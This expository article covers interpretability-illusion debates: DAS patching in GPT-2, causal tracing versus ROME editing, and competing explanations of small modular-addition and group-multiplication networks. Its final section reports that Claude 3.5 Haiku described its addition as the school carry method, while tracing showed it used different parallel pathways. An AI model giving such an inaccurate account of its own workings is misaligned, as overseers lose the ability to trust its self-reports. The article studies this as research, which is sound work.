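The circuit contains a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for this signal at layer 8 (counting from 0), both in the residual stream and in the MLP's 3,072 activations, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task. The patches came from sentences in which the two names had swapped places, and a successful patch would make GPT-2 prefer the wrong name.

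The table shows how much each patch reduced the score difference. A reduction above 100 per cent means the average preference reversed. The last column shows how often GPT-2 changed its answer.

| What they patched | Reduction in score difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
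| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaved much like the diagonal in the example. Removing its disconnected part eliminated most of its effect. Replacing the whole MLP activation made GPT-2 slightly more confident in the right name. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in the corresponding test.

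Makelov and colleagues got the most damaging result for the MLP direction when they replaced the MLP's learned weights with random ones. They could still find a direction there, and its effect was even stronger. Overfitting does not explain the results on the names task, because they tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

The same paper also tested factual recall in GPT2-XL, a larger model. For pairs of landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, changing MLP activations along certain directions often made the model give the other landmark's city. Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated the effect, and replacing the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

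Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common. If one part of a model sends a feature to a later part through the residual stream, every MLP in between receives the feature too. Each MLP's activations will vary with the feature, partly in disconnected dimensions, and some direction in those activations will be able to push the output the right way. DAS can combine the disconnected dimensions with that direction even if the MLP plays no role in the task. Makelov and colleagues support this argument with some measurements, but they demonstrated the effect itself only on names and facts.

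They do not reject patching or DAS, but they recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything the model adds at a given position passes through it, and looking for evidence beyond a change in the output. For the residual direction, they showed which heads write to it, studied how it behaves on ordinary web text, and compared it with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.78, versus about 0.03 for random directions.

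### The reply from the developers of DAS

Several developers of DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". In their view, the directions are normal in distributed representations, where a feature is spread over many numbers and no set of axes is privileged.

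The two-number example illustrates Wu and colleagues' point. We described it with the axes x₁ and x₂, but the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 describe it just as well. Along the first diagonal, the feature contributes x₁/2 to the output, and along the second it contributes −x₁/2. In this description, the network carries the feature to the output twice, with opposite signs, and the patch changes one of these contributions. Wu and colleagues say they would regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

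They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test. Their counterexample is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues consider the third axis, (0, 0, 1), a sound direction and the diagonal, (1, 1, 0)/√2, an illusory one. Patching along either direction from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5.

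Wu and colleagues removed the part of the sound direction that cannot affect the output, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder raised the output only to 1.8, so the sound direction would fail the test.

This result depends on the remainder's length, which is about 0.45, while the patching formula requires a length of 1. With the remainder rescaled to length 1, the patch gives 5 and the sound direction passes, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. But the illusory direction then passes too, because its remainder points the same way. The network outputs a single number, so only one direction can affect that number directly, and every remainder lies along that direction. The test therefore cannot separate the sound direction from the illusory one in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader objection. The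 test can be more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP outputs 768 numbers.

Their criticism of the experiments is partly about measurement. The MLP patch changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, which they count as finding nothing. They routinely see much higher figures in their own work, such as about 85 per cent for a reasoning task in the model Alpaca. They also point out that a large percentage reduction can mean very little. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the score difference but doesn't change the model's behaviour.

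That is correct, but GPT-2 is rarely so undecided on this task. For a typical sentence, a 46.7 per cent reduction in the log odds lowers the odds from about 35 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that such an effect matters because several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, and three parts with this effect would together reverse the answer.

The objection to the factual experiment is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that makes the model output "Rome" in this one case might not represent locations. Wu and colleagues would instead train on many examples and test on others.

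When they repeated the names experiment, their measurements agreed with the earlier ones. Patching the residual stream at layer 8 changed about 70 per cent of the answers, while patching the MLP changed about 4 per cent. They also found that the signal about the names' positions was spread over many attention heads. No single head at layer 8 was enough to change the answer, and the two most important heads together changed less than 20 per cent of the answers.

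### What the two sides still disagree about

Both sides agree that the layer-8 MLP contributes little to the task. They disagree about how to describe a direction in it that changes the output when patched. One side says the network does not use this direction. The other says the direction carries a real signal, which another direction cancels.

No intervention on the MLP's activation can distinguish between these descriptions, because they are the same computation written in different coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and say they cannot rule out cancellation. They consider it unlikely because it would have to be nearly exact in one MLP after another, and because their random MLP also produced the effect. They also assume that heads and MLPs are natural units for an explanation. Without that assumption, an explanation could freely mix numbers from different units, and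 it would be much harder to defend calling the direction illusory. Small networks provide clearer examples of incompatible explanations that fit equally well.

For predicting GPT-2's behaviour, the choice of description matters less than the claim someone draws from the patch. On both descriptions, changing this direction can shift the answer, but GPT-2 does not rely on this MLP to find the right name. An engineer who thought it did would expect replacing the whole MLP activation to hurt performance, but the replacement slightly increased GPT-2's confidence in the right name.

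### Searching for hidden pathways in other models

Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, later co-wrote a more general description of the risk. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that DAS and two other common kinds of intervention push activations outside the range they have in ordinary runs. For example, if activations fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle.

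An intervention can produce activations that differ from those the model normally produces. Grant and colleagues consider the difference harmless if it does not affect what later layers compute, and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways. Whether the difference matters also depends on what the intervention is meant to show. Someone who only wants to control a model may not care which pathway an intervention uses.

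In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often DAS uses hidden pathways by planting some in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. They added units to each model and made sure that these units did nothing on any test sentence. After a successful intervention, they could switch the units off and see whether the intervention still worked.

One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" rather than "she". When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on this task worked mainly through those pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was at most about 7 per cent in GPT-2 but up to 76 per cent in the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training DAS to produce an answer evidently does not steer it towards the model's own mechanism.

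Distrusting patches that create unusual activations failed as a safeguard, because successes through a planted pathway often lay closer to ordinary activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen had more success examining later layers, where they forced each unit to stay within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. In GPT-2, they could also train DAS with a penalty for unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that depended on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 per cent.

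In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard interventions depended on units outside their normal range. The main exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen prevented from using the most obvious directions. About 30 per cent of this version's successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious.

These low rates are only partly reassuring. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 per cent of cases where single units left their normal range, but at most 2.6 per cent of cases where only the combination of values was unusual. The rates are also weak evidence about directions inside MLPs, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer problems.

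*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares patching each learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same place. In CausalGym, a published set of 29 language tasks, patching the direction learned by DAS typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. This can happen only if patching the rest of the activation has the opposite effect. In the two-number example, patching one diagonal changes the output by −1, patching the other changes it by +1, and patching the whole activation changes it by 0. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that effects in real networks approximately add up in the same way.

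They trace most of the excess to the usual training objective for DAS, which keeps rewarding a bigger effect. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of patching the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. With the usual objective, DAS also found directions that changed the output at 4,300 of 4,630 places where patching the whole activation had no clear effect, though most of these changes were small.

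The comparison helps check claims about effect size, but it does not settle the dispute over which effects are illusions. The residual direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7 against 123.6 per cent). In their three-number network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that whether to call an effect an illusion is still a matter of interpretation.

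Another option is to choose directions without looking at the output. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divided GPT-2's activations into groups of directions that are as independent of each other as possible. They patched each group in five tests, four based on the names circuit. The effect was concentrated in a few groups. On a scale where 1 is complete concentration, the average score was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random division. The method did not train these groups to change the answer, so a large effect is better evidence that they correspond to something in the model.

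### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers who edit facts in language models ran into a similar problem. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle". In one example, this reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations at one position in a few neighbouring layers and measured the recovery,

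(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised).

If restoring them raised the probability to 0.462, the result would be 0.461/0.922 = 0.5, or half of the possible recovery. On average, the largest effects in the MLPs were in the early to middle layers, at the last word of the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore designed ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one MLP in that region. ROME worked very well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

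Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and used ROME to replace them with false ones, such as a university in Madrid being in Sweden. For many facts, causal tracing pointed to layers well outside the region that editors usually choose. Yet editing layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, achieved 99 per cent of the possible increase in the false answer's probability. The figure was above 96 per cent at every other layer they tried except the last.

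Tracing results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13).

Tracing explained little of the variation in how well edits worked, even when there was much more left to explain than with ROME alone. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Averaged over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to work on a prompt with the same kind of noise that tracing uses.

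These results show that causal tracing does not show which layer to edit for a particular fact. They also show that a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer, since an edit anywhere along the path to the output can change the answer. The results don't count against tracing as evidence of where information about a fact is present when the model answers. Hase and colleagues likewise conclude that tracing and editing are suited to different questions, but they credit tracing with drawing attention to the last word of the subject, which is on average a better place to apply ROME than other words.

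Makelov and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. ROME changes an MLP's weight matrix to W′ = W + abᵀ, which adds (b · x)a to the MLP's output for an activation x. The edit therefore measures x along one direction and pushes the output along another, much as a patch of a single direction does. For edits to layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, they found interventions on a single direction that closely approximated ROME. When they removed the disconnected part of these directions, the interventions produced less than 0.1 per cent of the possible increase in the false answer's probability.

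An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP that never held the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't object to this as a way of editing, since an edit is meant to change the model. Wu and colleagues' objection to training on a single pair of facts applies to the patching experiment, not to this comparison with ROME. But the comparison is approximate. It shows how edits can work in the wrong place but doesn't prove that they usually do.

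Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the same possibility for edits meant to make a model safer. An edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour might suppress the behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use, and leave the original pathway intact. They have not tested this.

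## Small networks that researchers fully inspected and explained in conflicting ways

Experts have explained the same very small networks in conflicting ways, and some of the disputes are still open. Researchers can read every weight in these networks and run them on every possible input, and each network learned a single task whose right answers mathematicians can state exactly. The disputes suggest that experts don't misread GPT-2 only because it is too large to inspect completely.

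### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours. After p − 1 the count returns to 0, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a much smaller relative of GPT-2, to add modulo 113. The network had fewer than 250,000 weights and only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, each a pair of numbers. It was trained on 30 per cent of these pairs. It first memorised them, and learned to add the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

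Nanda and colleagues' explanation is that the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. Apart from a weight on each cosine, it scores a possible answer c by

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where a and b are the inputs and k runs over a few frequencies. A frequency of k means that the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go around the circle k times. A cosine is never larger than cos(0) = 1, so the right answer always scores highest. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the scores are:

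| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score here, but extra frequencies widen the gap between that score and the second-highest. They matter more with 113 numbers, where a single cosine would score the right answer only 0.0015 above the next-best one. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

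On this account, the computation has three steps for each frequency, with w = 2πk/p:

1. The network looks up the cosine and sine of wa and wb.
2. It combines them into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and does the same for the sine.
3. It combines the results with stored values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) to score each answer.

The second step is the hard one because it multiplies two values that both depend on the input, whereas a unit normally multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. Nanda and colleagues say the attention heads and the MLP carry out this step together.

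Nanda and colleagues had a lot of evidence for their explanation. The formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70 per cent. The explanation also revealed that the circuit had been forming for thousands of passes before the network's answers to new pairs improved, which test results could not show. They wrote that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm" these networks learned.

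### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One kind was standard, and the other had its attention fixed to weight the inputs equally, which removed the network's easiest way of multiplying them.

The second network also placed the numbers on circles, but it seemed to do something else with them. In what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the positions of a and b. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction from the centre shows which "slice" it belongs to and therefore what the sum is. The resulting score has an extra factor:

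score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The factor depends on how far apart a and b are. If they lie almost opposite each other, their average is close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. The two algorithms therefore make different predictions about three sums that all equal 1 modulo 7 (again with k = 1):

| Sum | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
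|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

The network with fixed attention behaved as the Pizza algorithm would. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle at a time, its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on that distance. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

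The wrong formula's 75 per cent is worrying, but algebra shows why it was so high. The Pizza's extra factor averages about 2/π over all pairs, and its square averages about 1/2, so the Clock formula should explain (2/π)²/(1/2) = 8/π², or 81 per cent, of the variance of a perfect Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured the same 81 per cent on artificial data when either formula was fitted to the other's output, and warns that explained variance alone does not distinguish the two. Nanda and colleagues reported 95 per cent for their own network, which is more than the Clock formula would explain if the network were a pure Pizza.

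Another of their tests is weaker evidence for the Clock than it seems. They kept only the parts of the MLP's activations that depend on the sum a + b, and the error fell by 77 per cent. Doing the same to a pure Pizza network would average the extra factor out to a constant, leaving the Clock formula. The edited network would then handle 2 + 6 as well as it handles 4 + 4, so its error could also fall, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the original network used the Clock.

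Zhong and colleagues therefore proposed two more specific measures. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses should match in a Pizza, which adds the inputs, but not in a Clock, which multiplies them. The measure was 99 per cent for the network with fixed attention and 33 per cent for the standard one. *Distance irrelevance* runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the right answer's score does not depend on a − b. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. When they mixed the two designs in different proportions, the networks changed from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly as the share of learned attention rose.

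Neither algorithm covers most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was 6 to 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or in three-dimensional curves, which they left for later work. Their threshold for a clean circle was strict, so some of the remaining networks may have used a rough version of one of the two algorithms. Even so, someone who had fully inspected one network would have had a poor idea of how the next one worked.

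### One algorithm after all?

Two 2025 papers by overlapping groups of researchers argue that the variety is less than it seems. The first, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, compares the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for finding a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Numbers that share a remainder, such as 3, 10 and 17 when divided by 7, form a *coset*, and the solution is the one number below 91 that belongs to both cosets.

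A prime such as 59 has no factors except 1 and itself, so it has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate cosets instead. A neuron of a given frequency is active for answers that lie close together on its circle. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, a neuron with frequency 1 that is centred on the right answer, 1, is active for 0, 1 and 2. A neuron with frequency 2 and the same centre is active for 1, 4 and 5, because the numbers come in a different order on its circle, so 1 is the only answer for which both neurons are active.

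McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons of many networks with simple fitted waves, and the networks stayed accurate under most training conditions. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues regard the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, without denying that they are different circuits.

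In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the two circuits differ. They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, and looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in these neurons' inputs, and the points plotted along them filled a disc. Adding pairs of points on a circle, as the Pizza does, produces a disc, whereas the Clock should put every sum on the circle's edge. The neurons of both networks were also most active when a and b were close. After examining hundreds of other networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

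Their own appendix contains reasons to doubt that the networks are the same. They compared the two designs with a statistic that is 0 when two sets of measurements have the same distribution. It was only about 0.03 for the pairs of inputs that activated each neuron most, but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference, although some individual networks of the two kinds still overlapped. They also describe attention as a weak way of multiplying, and report that a few neurons in the standard transformers contain the product terms that the Clock needs. Those neurons matter because their theorem rules out the Clock only if every first-layer neuron responds to a simple sum of two waves.

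The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* added modulo 31 and had a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976 in every run. That rules out the Pizza's pattern in their output but does not establish that they use the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found similarly high values in networks that receive a and b side by side and do not multiply them in the first layer.

All these accounts describe the same circles, a small number of frequencies in networks like these, and scores built from cosines. They differ on the step in between, where the network combines the two inputs. The original evidence was least specific about this step. Zhong and colleagues worked out an example of a Pizza circuit, then found that real networks used a more complicated version.

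Apparent differences between networks can also come from how researchers order the numbers. In 2024, Furuta and colleagues reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, unlike those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes this difference to the ordering. Modulo a prime, we can write every number except 0 as a power of one fixed number, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 = 3¹ and 5 = 3⁵, so 3 × 5 = 3⁶ = 1. If we order the numbers by exponent instead of by size, a multiplication network that seemed to use every frequency turns out to use a few, much like one trained on addition.

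### Rearranging five objects

A similar dispute arose over a harder task, learning the multiplication table of a finite group. A finite group is a set of elements that we can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which mathematicians call S₅. Doing one rearrangement after another gives a third, so the table for S₅ has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Researchers train a network on part of the table and test it on the rest. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out that the network is tested on new combinations of rearrangements it has already seen, so it has to learn the rule for combining them.

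Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. They explained it with *representations*, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For S₅, a simple choice is a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that records which position each object moves to. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by

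score(c) = trace of ρ(abc⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the 5 × 5 example, the trace counts the objects that stay in place. If c is the right answer, then undoing c and doing ab moves nothing, and the trace is 5. If c is wrong by one swap, the trace is 3.

The network used a 4 × 4 version, whose trace is always one less, and a 1 × 1 version that records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The earlier account by Nanda and colleagues is therefore a special case of this one.

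The two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the rest did not worsen the network's performance, but removing the 4 × 4 representation from the scores made it worse than guessing. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis for seven groups and concluded that all their networks used this algorithm, although the representations they learned varied between training runs.

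The evidence was again weakest for the step that combines the inputs. In the neurons that handled the 4 × 4 matrices, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance, and another 12 per cent matched none of the expected terms. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that this unexplained 12 per cent was a by-product of multiplying with such simple units, and removing it did not affect performance.

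In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up for S₅ and reached a different conclusion. Almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, and each value corresponded to a coset, such as all the rearrangements that move the object in position 5 to position 1.

Suppose a neuron checks whether two rearrangements, applied one after the other, move the object in position 5 to position 1. The first moves that object to some position m, and the second moves whatever is in some position n to position 1, so the combination moves the object from 5 to 1 only if m = n. In Stander and colleagues' example, the neuron gives the five possible positions the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for m, and the same values with opposite signs for n. The two values add up to zero exactly when m = n.

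The neuron then applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, so its output is 0 if the values cancel or if their sum is negative. A second neuron with all its signs reversed outputs a positive number when that sum is negative, so both neurons output 0 only for a true match. There are 25 possible pairs of starting and final positions, and checking all of them identifies the rearrangement without any matrix multiplication.

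The outputs alone cannot show which account is right. In the 5 × 5 example, the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, which is also the number of these 25 cosets that contain both ab and c. A network that multiplied matrices and one that counted matching cosets could therefore produce identical scores for all 14,400 pairs. Stander and colleagues also tested their circuit with interventions, but they wrote that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about such conclusions, even in a setting this simple.

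### A third account, and a way to check it

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied the same kind of network and found a structure that both earlier groups had missed. (Wilson Wu, the lead author, is not the Wu who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) The network stores a small set of vectors, and the representation's matrices only rearrange these vectors among themselves. For S₅ there are five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. For the group of rearrangements of four objects, they can be the corners of a tetrahedron.

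The main circuits score an answer z to the product of x and y by

score(z) = −Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × ReLU[a · (b − b′)],

where b and b′ run over all pairs of vectors in the set and a is a fixed vector. If z is right, then x⁻¹zy⁻¹ changes nothing and the first factor is simply b · b′. This product is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but in that case the second factor is 0. The right answer therefore avoids the largest penalties. A wrong answer moves b′ onto a different vector, so some of the large products now count.

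For S₅, suppose the vectors have squared length 0.8 and their values along a are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The right answer then scores 4. An answer with two neighbouring vectors swapped scores 3, and one with the order of all five vectors reversed scores −2.

This explains how both earlier groups could have found something real. Chughtai and colleagues were right that the weights contain a representation. But its matrices only rearrange five vectors, so x and y can each contribute only five possible values to a neuron's input, and these values correspond to the cosets that Stander and colleagues saw. In Wu and colleagues' view, neither earlier account fully explains the network's behaviour.

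They did not want to rest this judgement on which story sounded best, so they used a test called a *compact proof*, which Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. The idea is that a good explanation of a network should let us guarantee its accuracy with less work than trying every input. A program receives the weights and the explanation and does the following:

1. It builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes.
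2. It calculates how far ahead the right answer is in the idealised network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

If the idealised network puts the right answer 5 points ahead, and its difference from the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The share of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed lower bound on the real network's accuracy. The bound holds whether or not the explanation is true, so a false explanation cannot raise it above the true accuracy. A false explanation can only produce an idealised network that differs too much from the real one, so that few inputs pass.

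An explanation saves computation through the structure it identifies. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the right answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs, and the program does not have to calculate that margin 14,400 times. If an explanation describes no useful structure, the program can either run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but needs no explanation, or guarantee an accuracy of at least 0 per cent, which is trivially true.

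For networks trained on S₅, Wu and colleagues used the new explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy about three times faster than by trying every pair. The guaranteed accuracy was at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. They could not obtain any useful bound from the two earlier explanations alone.

That is good evidence that the new account is more complete, but a weak bound does not show that an explanation is false. The explanation may correctly describe part of a network but leave out too much to support a guarantee, as seems to have happened with the earlier two. For the 55 per cent of networks without a 95 per cent guarantee, the explanation may be wrong, or the limit on the difference may be too loose. Even a strong bound does not prove that the explanation is the only one, since another might give a better guarantee with less work.

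The same approach has helped with networks that do addition. As Wu and colleagues report, Yip and colleagues (2024) found that the ReLU neurons in these networks together approximate an integral, much as a row of thin strips approximates the area under a curve. This let them bound the network's error with little computation and describe what the MLP computes specifically enough to check.

### How many explanations can fit one network?

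In these disputes, researchers eventually found evidence that favoured one account or showed how two accounts fitted together. Such evidence may not exist in cases of non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this problem to *underspecification*, where the data are insufficient to choose between explanations, and *overdetermination*, where the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone.

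In an invented example, a network receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if they differ. Its four hidden units are two copies of ReLU(a − b) and two copies of ReLU(b − a), and the output is "yes" if any of them is active.

Suppose we look for a circuit, meaning a subset of units that gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. Any subset with at least one unit of each kind works, so 9 of the 15 subsets pass. If we also require that the circuit contain no unnecessary units, four remain, and we can't use the test to choose between them. Removing one unit at a time would be even more misleading, because the answer is overdetermined and never changes, so every unit looks irrelevant. Removing units in pairs reveals the duplicates.

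Suppose we have chosen one circuit with two units and want to know how the output depends on them. The output might be "yes" when at least one unit is active, or only when exactly one is. No input activates both units, so both descriptions fit all four inputs, a problem called underspecification. Forcing both units on would show which description is correct, but it would also put the network in a state that no input produces. That kind of intervention caused the dispute over GPT-2.

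In 2025, Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched for explanations of toy networks. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even for networks with random weights. Sparse autoencoders also find readable features in random networks, and both results are troubling for the same reason. The same paper notes that the more explanations a researcher considers, the more likely they are to find a false one that fits.

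It recommends that researchers address underspecification by narrowing the range of explanations they accept, for example by requiring simple ones, and address overdetermination with more targeted interventions, such as removing the units in pairs. Neither remedy guarantees a unique answer. In the invented network, four circuits still qualify when researchers require simplicity, and none of them shows that the network has a spare copy of everything.

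### Can conflicting accounts all be true?

One reply is that many of these accounts do not conflict, because they describe the network at different levels. McCracken and colleagues draw a comparison with breadth-first search, a method of exploring a set of linked points that visits the nearest ones first. Two programs can use this method but store the points differently, and their machine code may be very different. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) makes the same point about modular addition, where many different circuits can carry out the same algorithm.

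This reply works for some of the cases. The four minimal circuits in the invented network are all parts of one fuller description. A third group of researchers later showed that representations and cosets are two views of the same five vectors. Neither original paper had presented its account as one view among several.

The Clock and the Pizza both add on circles, but they give different scores for 2 + 6, so they cannot both describe how one network handles a given frequency. A more abstract description avoids the conflict by predicting less. If we know only that a network narrows down the answer with approximate cosets, we cannot say which sums will be hardest for it. That may be enough for someone comparing many networks, but an engineer who wants to know where a particular network is likely to fail needs an accurate account at the more detailed level.

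The choice of level also matters in larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, which also adds on circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The model uses the same machinery for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The researchers found several interacting mechanisms, so calling them "the addition circuit" would wrongly suggest a single self-contained one.

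## A language model that adds numbers one way and describes another

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, also adds with several mechanisms at once. Unlike a network trained only on sums, it can also give its own account of how it got the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Asked how, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens to make 9. This is the method children learn at school, and few readers would have doubted the explanation. But when the researchers traced the computation that produced 95, they found a different method.

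### Two pathways to 95

One pathway roughly estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. These feature labels are also approximate.

The other pathway finds the last digit. It has features for numbers that end in 6 and for numbers that end in 9, and a "lookup" feature that activates when the model adds one of each. The lookup feature then activates a feature for sums that end in 5, much as someone who has memorised 6 + 9 = 15 knows the last digit without counting.

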